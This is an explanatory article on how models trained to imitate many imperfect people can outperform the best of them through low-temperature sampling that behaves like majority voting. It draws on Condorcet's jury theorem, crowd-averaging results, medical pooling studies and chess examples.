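# How a model that imitates many imperfect people can outperform each of them: majority voting and low-temperature sampling

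## The idea and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to behave by predicting what people did. Its training data record the behaviour but not how well it worked. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) defines the subject as learning from demonstrations "in the absence of reward feedback". A chess model of this kind is trained on many human games to predict the next move, without labels showing which moves were good. Large language models begin in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes their fundamental training objective as next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. Much of the training text comes from people and includes their errors.

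A model like this would be expected to do no better than the people it copies, because the more closely it matches them, the more faithfully it should reproduce their mistakes. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) described such methods as "typically unable to outperform the demonstrator". Earlier methods that did outperform the demonstrator relied on extra information, such as repeated questions to a human, a hand-written reward, or a ranking of the demonstrations from worse to better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started from the same expectation and described a method that needs none of these. It needs many people whose mistakes differ, and a small change in how one draws moves from the trained model.

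### The novice and the auditorium

Zhang and Malach (2024), who co-wrote the paper, explain the idea with a story in *Transcendence*, a blog post for Harvard's Kempner Institute. Ben, who has never played chess, faces Shannon, a decent player rated 1400, where the average is about 1500. They play in front of a huge auditorium full of players rated 1000, who know the game but aren't very good at it. The whole audience wants Ben to win. Before each of his moves, everyone shouts a recommendation, and Ben plays the one he hears loudest.

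Suppose Shannon attacks Ben's queen. Some of the audience miss the threat and shout for an irrelevant move, but more of them see it. Players at this level may well blunder several times in a game, though at different moments, so those blundering on any one move are usually outnumbered, and Ben rarely hears them over the rest. Zhang and Malach expect him to play better than any member of the audience and to give Shannon a competitive game.

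Ben plays the move that the most people shout for, even if they are less than half of the hall. If 40 people in a hundred shout for the queen's retreat, 30 for a pawn capture, 20 for a check and 10 for a rook move, he retreats the queen. This is strictly a plurality vote, but the AI literature usually calls it majority voting.

The story is an illustration, not an experiment. Following the audience's advice works only if most of them don't make a mistake on the same move. If capturing the pawn is a trap that most players at this level fall for, most of the audience will tell Ben to take the pawn, and he will.

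### From a crowd to a model

A model that has learned from the audience members' games can take their place. Each of those players is a demonstrator, meaning a person (simulated in some experiments) whose behaviour is in the training data. The papers often say "expert" instead, but the word doesn't imply skill. Zhang and colleagues use it for any individual player in their data, however weak.

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which *LM-GRASP* (2026) describes as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a situation and an action. In chess, the situation *s* is the game so far and the action *a* is the move the player made. Training minimizes the average penalty −log π(*a* | *s*), where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave to the player's actual move. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The formula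 ignores how good the move was, so the model gets a low penalty for predicting a blunder the player made and a high one for predicting a brilliant move the player missed.

Such a model outputs a probability distribution, which is a list of the options with probabilities that add up to 1. For Ben's position, the list might be queen's retreat 0.4, pawn capture 0.3, check 0.2 and rook move 0.1. A language model produces the same kind of list over tokens. After the words "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.1 over other tokens.

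These probabilities describe a group of people. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against thinking of a language model as a person, because it is trained to mimic a group whose members have their own abilities and biases. A model that imitated the group perfectly would reproduce its mixture, which is the average of the members' distributions. If half of the players would always retreat the queen in some position and the other half would always check, the mixture gives each move a probability of 0.5, even though no player is undecided.

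The usual way to choose a move from a distribution is sampling, which means drawing one option at random with the probabilities the distribution gives. A model that samples from Ben's list and meets the position a hundred times will retreat the queen about forty times and make the rook move about ten times. The pessimistic expectation is therefore correct for plain sampling, which reproduces the crowd's errors about as often as the crowd makes them.

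The temperature setting changes this. At temperature 1, the model samples from its distribution unchanged. Below 1, probability shifts towards the options that were already most likely. The usual computation raises every probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, so in Ben's position the queen's retreat rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and the rook move drops from 0.10 to 0.03. At temperature 0.1, the retreat's probability is about 0.95.

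Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the mode, the most probable option in the distribution, which here is the queen's retreat. Greedy decoding always picks the mode, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero. A greedy model given Ben's position a hundred times retreats the queen every time, just as Ben does when he follows the loudest shout.

This procedure does not check whether the mode is a good move, which depends on the kind of mistakes the demonstrators make. An idiosyncratic error is one that a single demonstrator makes but most others in the same situation do not, as when one player forgets about a bishop in the far corner. A shared error is one that many demonstrators make, such as falling for an opening trap that catches most beginners. Lowering the temperature suppresses idiosyncratic errors because each has low probability, an effect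 called denoising. But a shared error may be the mode, and then a lower temperature makes it more frequent. If most of the people who wrote a text corpus believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a greedy model of them would answer "Sydney" every time. Abreu and colleagues consider this a real limit on the idea, because non-experts on a topic often share the same misconceptions.

### What a chess rating measures

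Much of the evidence comes from chess, where there is a standard measure of skill. A rating is a number that a federation or a website estimates from a player's results against other rated players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. In the Elo system, which the international chess federation FIDE uses, a player with rating *R*₁ who meets a player with rating *R*₂ has an expected score of

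1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400)).

A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a gap of 200 points, the formula gives the stronger player 0.76. The official table in FIDE (2023) gives the same figure, with 0.24 for the weaker player. For a gap of 400 points, the table gives 0.92 and 0.08. The players in the auditorium are 400 points below Shannon, and Ben has to overcome that gap by listening. Any one of them playing her alone could expect about eight points from a hundred games.

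An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who scores 76 points from 100 games might have 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The choice of 200 points as a standard gap is partly historical, because the US Chess Federation already used 200 points as the width of a class of players, according to the course notes in University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). Arpad Elo, who devised the system, wanted that gap to correspond to an expected score of about 75 per cent. The formula uses the convenient number 400, which gives just under 76 per cent.

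The main chess experiments use games and ratings from Lichess, a free chess server that rates players with Glicko-2, a newer system than Elo's. Glickman (2000), who invented Glicko-2, wrote in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that the basic weakness of Elo's system is that it treats every rating as equally precise, however long or short the player's record. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is. When both players have well-established ratings, a 200-point gap means nearly the same in either system, but the ratings themselves do not carry over. New players on Lichess start at 1500 and the median stays close to that number, and Lichess' *Chess rating systems* tells users that ratings compare only players within the same pool. A rating of 1500 is therefore ordinary on Lichess, but it cannot be read as a FIDE rating of 1500.

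### Better than the best, not better than the average

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a model performing better than the best demonstrator in its training data, measured by average reward. Beating the average demonstrator does not count, and the two standards can be far apart even with only three players.

Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara each answer the same ten chess positions, choosing between two moves, one of which is right. Anna is wrong only on position 1 and scores nine. Boris is wrong on positions 2 to 5 and scores six. Clara is wrong on positions 4 to 7 and also scores six. Their average score is seven. Plain sampling from a model of the three amounts to picking one of them at random for each position and copying that person's answer, which also scores seven on average.

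If the three vote on each position, Boris and Clara outvote Anna on positions 4 and 5 with a wrong answer. On every other position at least two of the three are right, so the vote scores eight. That is higher than Boris's score, Clara's score and the average of all three, but the vote has not transcended, because Anna alone scores higher.

If Clara's four mistakes fell on positions 6 to 9 instead, the individual scores would still be nine, six and six, but no two players would be wrong on the same position. The vote would then be right on all ten positions and would beat Anna too. Whether a vote transcends therefore depends on where the players' mistakes overlap as well as on their individual scores.

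A model might beat the average of its demonstrators simply by resembling the stronger ones more than the weaker ones. The stricter standard rules out this explanation, because a model that beats every demonstrator must be getting something from the combination. In chess, researchers can apply the standard by setting a rating cap, the highest player rating allowed in the training games, and testing whether the model's rating exceeds it.

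### Votes among people and votes inside a model

Zhang and colleagues write that generative models "implicitly perform *majority voting*" over the people in their data. Here "implicitly" means that nobody counts votes, unlike in two procedures that are easy to confuse with this one.

In a vote among people, each person names one option and someone counts the votes, as Ben does by ear in the auditorium. Each person has one vote, so someone who barely prefers a move adds as much to its total as someone who is certain of it.

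Low-temperature sampling from a model of those people can give a different result from a majority vote. The model computes a mixture, which is the average of their probability distributions, and a low temperature makes the most probable option more likely to be drawn. The mixture reflects how strongly each person favours an option, while a vote counts only their favourite. Suppose that Anna and Boris each play move X with probability 0.51 and move Y with probability 0.49, while Clara always plays Y. If each votes for a favourite, X wins by two to one. In the mixture, X has probability 0.34 and Y has 0.66, so a greedy model, which always picks the most probable move, plays Y.

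A majority vote can be taken among samples from a single model. For example, someone asks a language model the same question twenty times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary, and keeps the most frequent final answer. When the samples are chains of reasoning, this technique is called self-consistency. It averages out the random variation in one model's answers, and it reflects the people behind the training data only as far as the model already does. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, that answer wins the vote.

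Voting among samples can also give a different answer from greedy decoding of the same model. Greedy decoding follows a single path by choosing the most probable token at each step, whereas voting counts the final answers of many sampled paths. Suppose the greedy path through an arithmetic problem has a probability of 0.2 and ends at 12, while four other paths, each with a probability of 0.15, end at 15. Greedy decoding gives 12, but a vote over enough samples gives 15, because the paths ending there have a total probability of at least 0.6.

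The three procedures are guaranteed to give the same answer only under certain conditions. These concern how strongly each person favours one option, how closely the model matches the mixture, and whether the answer is a single choice or a long sequence of choices.

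## How a vote cancels independent mistakes

A vote among people is the easiest of these procedures to analyse. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785, in a work on how likely majority decisions are to be correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions in modern form. Every voter has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of choosing correctly. The voters are independent, which means that learning that one is wrong gives no information about whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group, and its probability of being correct approaches 1 as the group grows.

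For an odd number of voters *n*, which rules out ties, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Suppose each voter is right with probability *p* = 0.6. Among three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. For 11 voters the formula gives 0.753, and for 101 voters it gives 0.979.

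When two voters join one who has been deciding alone, they change the decision only if they both disagree with the first voter. The probability that the first voter is wrong and both newcomers are right is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The probability that the first voter is right and both newcomers are wrong is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The newcomers therefore correct more decisions than they spoil, and the difference of 0.048 raises the probability of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.648. In a larger odd-sized group, two extra voters can change the decision only when the majority leads by one vote, but they are still more likely to correct a wrong decision than to spoil a right one.

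If *p* is below one half, the imbalance is reversed and every extra pair of voters makes the group worse. Voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.352 in a group of three, 0.247 in a group of 11 and 0.021 in a group of 101, so each of these groups would do better to follow any one member.

When voters are only slightly better than a coin toss, a majority vote needs a very large group to be reliable. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that if each voter has a probability *p* = 0.51 of being right, 1,001 voters reach the right decision with a probability of only 0.737. They also note that a version of the theorem holds for voters of unequal ability, as long as their average probability of being right is above one half.

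Independence is harder to satisfy. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, for example if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the idea that a huge group of real people would be infallible.

### More than two options

A chess position usually offers far more than two moves, and a weak player may find the best one less than half of the time. Condorcet's original theorem doesn't justify trusting a vote among such players. List and Goodin extended it to plurality votes over any number of options. Each voter must be more likely to choose the right option than to choose any particular wrong one, but can still be wrong most of the time. If the votes are also independent, the right option is more likely to win than any other, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

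By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for each option in a large enough crowd comes close to the probability that a single voter chooses it, so the most probable option also gets the most votes. In a small crowd, another option can still win by chance.

One of List and Goodin's calculations uses the same percentages as Ben's auditorium, where 40 per cent favour the queen's retreat. If the retreat is the right move and Ben hears only 11 players picked at random, it gets the most votes with probability 0.512. The probability rises to 0.873 with 101 players and 0.980 with 301. These figures count a tie for first place as a failure.

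Now suppose there are eight options, and each voter picks the right one with probability 0.3 and each of the seven wrong ones with probability 0.1. Each voter is wrong 70 per cent of the time. Among 100 voters, the right option gets about 30 votes and each wrong option about 10. The right option's lead over any one wrong option averages 20 votes, with a standard deviation of 6, so a wrong option catches up only if the lead falls more than three standard deviations below its average. Even with seven wrong options that could catch up, the right one wins outright more than 99 per cent of the time.

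| Probability of each option, right one first | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 0.35, 0.2, and three at 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.3, and seven at 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.52 | over 0.99 |

With 101 voters, the group whose members are each right 30 per cent of the time makes better decisions than the group whose members are each right 60 per cent of the time. This is because the first group's mistakes are spread over seven wrong options, while the second group's all fall on one. If voters were right 30 per cent of the time but chose one tempting wrong option 40 per cent of the time, a large group of them would almost always choose the wrong option.

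Voting works well for chess moves and numerical answers because mistakes tend to be spread over many wrong options. On a true-or-false question, all the mistakes land on the same answer. A middlegame chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, many of them bad, so players who go wrong can choose different moves. A sum has one correct answer and no limit on the number of wrong ones, so two people who each slip up somewhere in a long calculation will often get different results. People can still make the same mistake, because some wrong moves are natural to play and some slips in arithmetic are common.

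In chess, unlike in a sum, a position can have several good moves, which split the vote. If two equally good moves get 25 per cent each and a blunder gets 30 per cent, the blunder wins, although half of the players chose well. Rules that use each voter's full ranking do somewhat better than a plurality vote. In one of List and Goodin's examples, each of 51 voters favours the right option with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.3. A plurality vote then picks the right option with probability 0.666, and the Borda count, which scores options by their place in each voter's ranking, picks it with probability 0.760.

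### Averaging guesses

A vote works only if some people give the same answer. When people estimate a quantity such as a weight, their guesses are often all slightly different, so the usual way to combine them is to average them.

The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which Galton (1907) analysed in *Vox Populi*. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 entry cards that were defective or illegible and studied the other 787. He used the median as the crowd's estimate, because a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too high or too low. The median he published was 1,207 pounds, and he gave the true weight as 1,198.

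Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197, so it was correct to the nearest pound. One competitor had guessed 1,197 too, so the crowd's mean only tied with its best member.

It is also unclear how much the crowd knew about cattle. Galton mentioned that butchers and farmers took part, and Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the crowd was made up of experts. Galton replied that many entrants were probably not experts, because so many people had entered and some had guessed so wildly, but he admitted that he had no facts to check this.

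The reason averaging works is an identity, which means that it holds for any set of guesses whatever. Call the true value θ, the guesses *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and their mean *c*. Then

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

The left side is the squared error of the crowd's mean. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the individuals, and the second is their diversity, which measures how far their guesses lie from the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied the equation to groups of neural networks and called the disagreement between them "ambiguity". Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, applies it to groups of people and calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem, which he summarizes as crowd error equals average error minus diversity.

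To prove the identity, we split each person's error, *s*ᵢ − θ, into that person's difference from the mean, *s*ᵢ − *c*, and the mean's error, *c* − θ. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(*s*ᵢ − *c*)(*c* − θ). The cross terms cancel when averaged over everybody, because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average individual squared error is therefore the diversity plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the diversity from both sides gives the identity.

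Suppose three people guess the number of sweets in a jar that holds 100, and their guesses are 98, 110 and 122. Their squared errors are 4, 100 and 484, with an average of 196. The mean guess is 110, and the squared distances from it are 144, 0 and 144, with an average of 96. The identity gives the crowd a squared error of 196 − 96 = 100, which is correct because the mean guess is off by 10.

Diversity is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and the crowd's squared error can never be larger than the average individual's. The identity doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats its best member. In the example, the person who guessed 98 was wrong by 2 and easily beat the mean. The mean did badly because two of the three guesses were too high and the third was only slightly too low. If the guesses had been 90, 102 and 108, their mean would have been 100 and would have beaten all three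 people. A crowd can even do worse than most of its members. If two people correctly guess 100 and a third guesses 130, the mean is 110.

Even the guarantee that the mean beats the average member depends on the measure of error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the mean is expected to beat a randomly chosen guess under any strictly convex measure, such as squared error, in which each additional unit of error adds a larger penalty than the last. Under other measures, the guarantee can fail. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and any guess within five wins a prize. Guesses of 98 and 102 win, but a third guess of 130 raises the mean to 110, which wins nothing. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Page's identity rearranges a standard statistical formula and depends on squared error being convex, so it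 should not be treated as general advice to defer to the group.

The guarantee also does not apply to voting. Under squared error, the mean is never worse than the average guesser, however bad the guessers are. But a majority vote among people who are each right 40 per cent of the time is worse than the average voter, and it gets worse as the group grows. Choosing a chess move is like voting in this respect, because moves such as retreating the queen and giving check cannot be averaged.

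### When a group beats its best member

Neither the jury theorem nor the identity ensures that a group will beat its best member, which is the standard Zhang and colleagues set for transcendence. Suppose two voters are each right with probability 0.6, and a third, better voter is right with probability *p*. The two weaker voters are both right with probability 0.36, whatever the better voter thinks. They disagree with probability 0.48, and then the better voter decides. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.36 + 0.48*p*. If *p* is 0.65, this comes to 0.672, and the group beats its best member. If *p* is 0.9, it comes to 0.792, and the best member does better alone. The group and its best member are equally accurate when *p* is about 0.69.

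Medicine offers good data on this question because many doctors can judge the same image separately and researchers can later check who was right. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 judgements by 101 radiologists, who had examined 182 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decided whether to recall each woman for further examination. The researchers drew 2,500 random groups of each size, up to 15 radiologists, combined the decisions within each group, and compared the results with the women's known cancer status.

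On average, a single radiologist recalled 76.2 per cent of the women who had cancer and 33.6 per cent of those who did not. A simple majority vote improved both figures and beat the best radiologist in the group. Groups of nine got most of the benefit. Two more complex rules were slightly more accurate overall. One of them recalled a woman when the share of votes for recall passed a threshold, which the researchers set using half of the mammograms and tested on the other half. Depending on the threshold, a group of five using this rule could catch 86.1 per cent of cancers while recalling about as many healthy women as a single radiologist, or recall only 22.6 per cent of healthy women while catching about as many cancers.

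These are large gains, but smaller than Condorcet's formula predicts for independent voters. If five radiologists with the average rates made their mistakes independently, a plain majority would both catch about 91 per cent of the cancers and recall only about 21 per cent of the healthy women. In practice, a group of five had to trade one improvement against the other. Some mammograms are presumably difficult for almost everyone, so the radiologists' mistakes tend to coincide.

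The third rule in the study gave more weight to better radiologists. A radiologist who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the example with three voters, someone with *p* = 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20 and the two with *p* = 0.6 get 0.41 each, so the best voter always decides the outcome and the group is as accurate as that person. But this rule requires a record of how often each person has been right, which a model trained by plain imitation doesn't have.

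Later work by an overlapping team found a limit to the result. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied breast and skin cancer diagnoses. The data covered more than 20,000 diagnoses, according to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Diagnoses*. A group of doctors could beat its best member only if all of them were about equally accurate. If they differed too much, it was better to rely on the best one. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the lower back.

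In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, researchers pooled the diagnoses of physicians and trainees in several clinical fields. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than individual ones, and accuracy rose with group size.

### Carlsen against the World

In 2025 Chess.com staged a game much like the story of Ben's auditorium. Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-ranked player, played against a team open to any member of the site. Under the rules in Chess.com's *Announcing*, the team had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the move with the most votes was played. Members could vote as rarely as they liked. The game was Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a partly random arrangement, so memorized openings are of little use.

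In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS reported for Chess.com that more than 143,000 players had joined by the end and that the team forced a draw after 32 moves. The players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one player in nine voted on a typical move. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of the voters chose a bishop move that would have given away a piece, and the move that avoided this won by just 700 votes.

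The crowd of mostly ordinary players who held Carlsen to a draw did not vote independently, so the result is weaker support for the vote than it seems. Chess.com appointed five coaches, including the grandmaster Benjamin Bok, who according to *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* had recently finished ahead of Carlsen in an online tournament. The coaches regularly posted analysis below the board, where everyone could read it before voting. TarjeiJS counts more than 30,000 forum comments, and Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, described how the team learned to identify dangerous moves in advance and agree on sensible replies. The audience members in the story, by contrast, shout their own first ideas.

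The team's voters also included strong players, such as Craig Clawitter, a US national master who discussed the game in Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*. Voters had a day per move, so the strong players had time for deep analysis and the weaker ones had time to find out what the strong players thought. We therefore can't conclude from the draw that the team played better than its best member, or separate the effect of voting from the effect of good advice.

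A single game is weak evidence of the team's strength. Even a player rated 400 points below Carlsen, with an expected score of 0.08, might draw 16 games in a hundred against him, so one draw does not rule out a team of that strength. Carlsen also said that he had been slightly better early in the game and might then have played imprecisely.

Other crowds had lost similar games. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a team of nearly 70,000 players. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) reports that a few talented young players, including Irina Krush and Etienne Bacrot, dominated the analysis in that game with help from chess engines. They made the game so competitive that Kasparov had to put enormous effort into it. At a key moment, however, most voters did not follow their best advice,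 and Kasparov went on to win.

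## How imitation followed by low temperature becomes a vote

A model can replace Ben's auditorium in two steps. Training brings its probabilities close to the demonstrators' mixture, and a low temperature then favours the most popular option. Zhang and colleagues worked out what each step can achieve in an idealized setting with unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution.

### Why training produces the average

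Suppose that in some position 60 per cent of the players retreat the queen and 40 per cent capture a pawn. A model gives probability *q* to the retreat and 1 − *q* to the capture. Its average penalty in this position is

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The penalty is 0.693 if *q* is 0.5, 0.673 if *q* is 0.6 and 0.984 if *q* is 0.9. At 0.99 it reaches 1.85, because the penalty is large every time a player captures the pawn. The minimum is at exactly 0.6, so the penalty rises if the model gives the majority's move a higher probability than the share of players who chose it.

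The same holds for any number of options. Let *f*ᵢ(*a* | *s*) be the probability that demonstrator *i* chooses action *a* in situation *s*. Zhang and colleagues assume that each action in the data comes from one of *k* demonstrators, picked at random with equal chances. The actions in situation *s* then follow the mixture

*f̄*(*a* | *s*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*a* | *s*), added up over the demonstrators.

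The average penalty of a model π in this situation is −Σ *f̄* log π, added up over the actions that the demonstrators sometimes choose. Its technical name is cross-entropy. A model that equals the mixture has a cross-entropy of −Σ *f̄* log *f̄*, and the cross-entropy of any other model differs from this by

−Σ *f̄* log(π/*f̄*).

For every positive number *t*, log *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. The difference is therefore at least −Σ *f̄*(π/*f̄* − 1), which simplifies to Σ *f̄* − Σ π. The first sum is 1 and the second is at most 1, so no model has a lower cross-entropy than the mixture. Equality requires π = *f̄*, so only the mixture reaches the minimum.

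Real data are far from this ideal. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about 15 moves nearly every chess position is new, so the data usually contain only one player's move for each position. The model therefore has to use people's moves in similar positions to estimate what a crowd would have played, and we can't tell from the theory how good that estimate is.

### Plain sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

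To compare a model with its demonstrators, Zhang and colleagues assign a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) to each action in each situation. The average reward *R*(*f*) of a player or model *f* is what it earns on average over the test situations when it draws its actions from its own distribution. If *f̂* is the trained model, transcendence means that

*R*(*f̂*) > the largest of *R*(*f*₁), ..., *R*(*f*ₖ).

Their Proposition 1 rules this out at temperature 1. In the ideal setting *f̂* equals the mixture *f̄*, and expected reward is linear in the probabilities, which means that averaging the distributions averages the rewards:

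*R*(*f̂*) = *R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

An average cannot be larger than its largest member, so the model cannot beat the best demonstrator, and it can match the best one only if all the demonstrators are equally good. This is why plain sampling from the model of Anna, Boris and Clara only matched their average score.

The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in every situation. The conclusion also holds for fixed but unequal weights, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. The limit disappears only if the weights vary from one situation to another and favour people where they do well, as when people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues analyse this case.

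### What a lower temperature does

Sharpening is the general name for what a low temperature does to a distribution. In symbols, the usual rule for temperature τ replaces each probability *p* with

*p*^(1/τ) / Σ *p*^(1/τ), where the sum runs over all the options.

Suppose five moves have probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. At τ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared, giving 0.1225, 0.0625, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.245, raises the top move's probability from 0.35 to 0.50.

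| Temperature | Move A | Move B | Move C | Moves D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |

The rule raises the ratio between any two options' probabilities to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.25, move A goes from 3.5 to 150 times as likely as move D, but only from 1.4 to 3.8 times as likely as move B. Rare mistakes therefore disappear at moderately low temperatures, but a mistake nearly as common as the best move remains until the temperature is close to zero. Its probability can even rise slightly at first as the temperature falls, as move B's does.

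Zhang and colleagues print a different formula. The usual rule divides the logarithms of the probabilities by τ and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. Their formula uses the probabilities instead of the logarithms, which flattens the distribution unless the temperature is very low. In the example, it gives move A a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.34 at τ = 0.25, both below the original 0.35.

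This is probably a notation error, because the paper describes temperature 1.0 in the chess experiments as the original distribution, which is true only under the usual formula. It doesn't affect the proofs, which depend only on the limit as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit, both formulas put all the probability on the most likely option, or split it equally if several are tied.

### When the most probable move is good enough

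Lowering the temperature never changes how the options rank by probability, so it helps only if the most likely option is good. By Proposition 2, a model outperforms the best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it does so under greedy decoding, where it always picks the most likely option.

As the temperature approaches zero, the model's probabilities approach those of the greedy model, and its average reward approaches the greedy model's average reward. If the greedy model beats the best demonstrator by some margin, then at a low enough temperature the sampled model's reward is within that margin of the greedy model's, so it also beats the best demonstrator. Conversely, if the model beats the best demonstrator at every temperature in the proposition's range, then so does the greedy model, because the range includes zero, which is greedy decoding.

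The condition can easily fail. Suppose every demonstrator finds the correct move with probability 0.9 in four positions out of ten. In the other six, each finds it with probability 0.45 and otherwise makes the same mistake as the others. Each demonstrator then averages 6.3 correct moves out of ten. A greedy model of them gets the four easy positions right and the other six wrong. Its score of four is lower than every demonstrator's average.

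Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. Their formal proof of this connection shows only that the softmax formula picks out the largest number in a list as the temperature approaches zero. The result is a vote because the list is the mixture, in which each demonstrator has one vote but may split it between several options. If nobody splits a vote, the greedy model plays the option that would win an ordinary plurality vote.

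A crowd can do better when its members split their votes among several moves. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with two demonstrators who are usually wrong, but in different ways. Suppose each plays the correct move with probability 0.45 and a bad move, different for each, with probability 0.55. If each voted only for their most likely move, the correct move would get no votes. A model that imitates both averages their probabilities, which gives the correct move 0.45 and each bad move 0.275, so it always plays the correct move when it samples greedily.

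#### One person who sometimes guesses

Proposition 3 shows that the method also works with a single demonstrator, who plays a best move except when, with probability ρ, they pick any move at random. In a position with 30 moves, one of them best, and with ρ = 0.5, the demonstrator plays the best move with a probability of about 0.52 and each of the others with a probability of about 0.02. A greedy model that imitates this demonstrator always picks the most probable move, so it plays perfectly.

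This works because the demonstrator's guesses vary from one occasion to the next. If the demonstrator always answered a particular opening with the same bad move, the greedy model would play that move too.

#### Specialists who guess outside their field

Proposition 4 considers a group of demonstrators and divides all situations into fields, one per demonstrator. Each demonstrator plays perfectly in their own field and picks moves at random in the others. If the test covers at least two of the fields, then at a low enough temperature a model that imitates the group outperforms every demonstrator.

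Suppose there are ten specialists, every position has 30 moves, one of them correct, and the test positions are spread evenly over the ten fields. Each specialist is always right in one field and right 1 time in 30 in the other nine, so each has an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, or 13 per cent.

In each position, the mixture contains one specialist who knows the answer and nine who are guessing. The correct move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, and each of the 29 wrong moves has 0.9/30 = 0.03. Plain sampling is therefore right 13 per cent of the time, as often as each specialist. The model is right 39 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, 92 per cent at 0.25, and always when it is greedy.

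A single demonstrator who guesses nine times out of ten would produce the same mixture. The training objective is therefore the same in both cases, and so is the greedy model's output.

The result is fragile because it depends on the guesses being spread evenly. Suppose that in some position the nine non-specialists each play one tempting wrong move with probability 0.15 and spread the rest evenly over the other 29 moves. The tempting move then has a probability of 0.135 in the mixture and the correct move 0.126, so a mild shared preference for one mistake is enough to outvote the only person who knows the answer.

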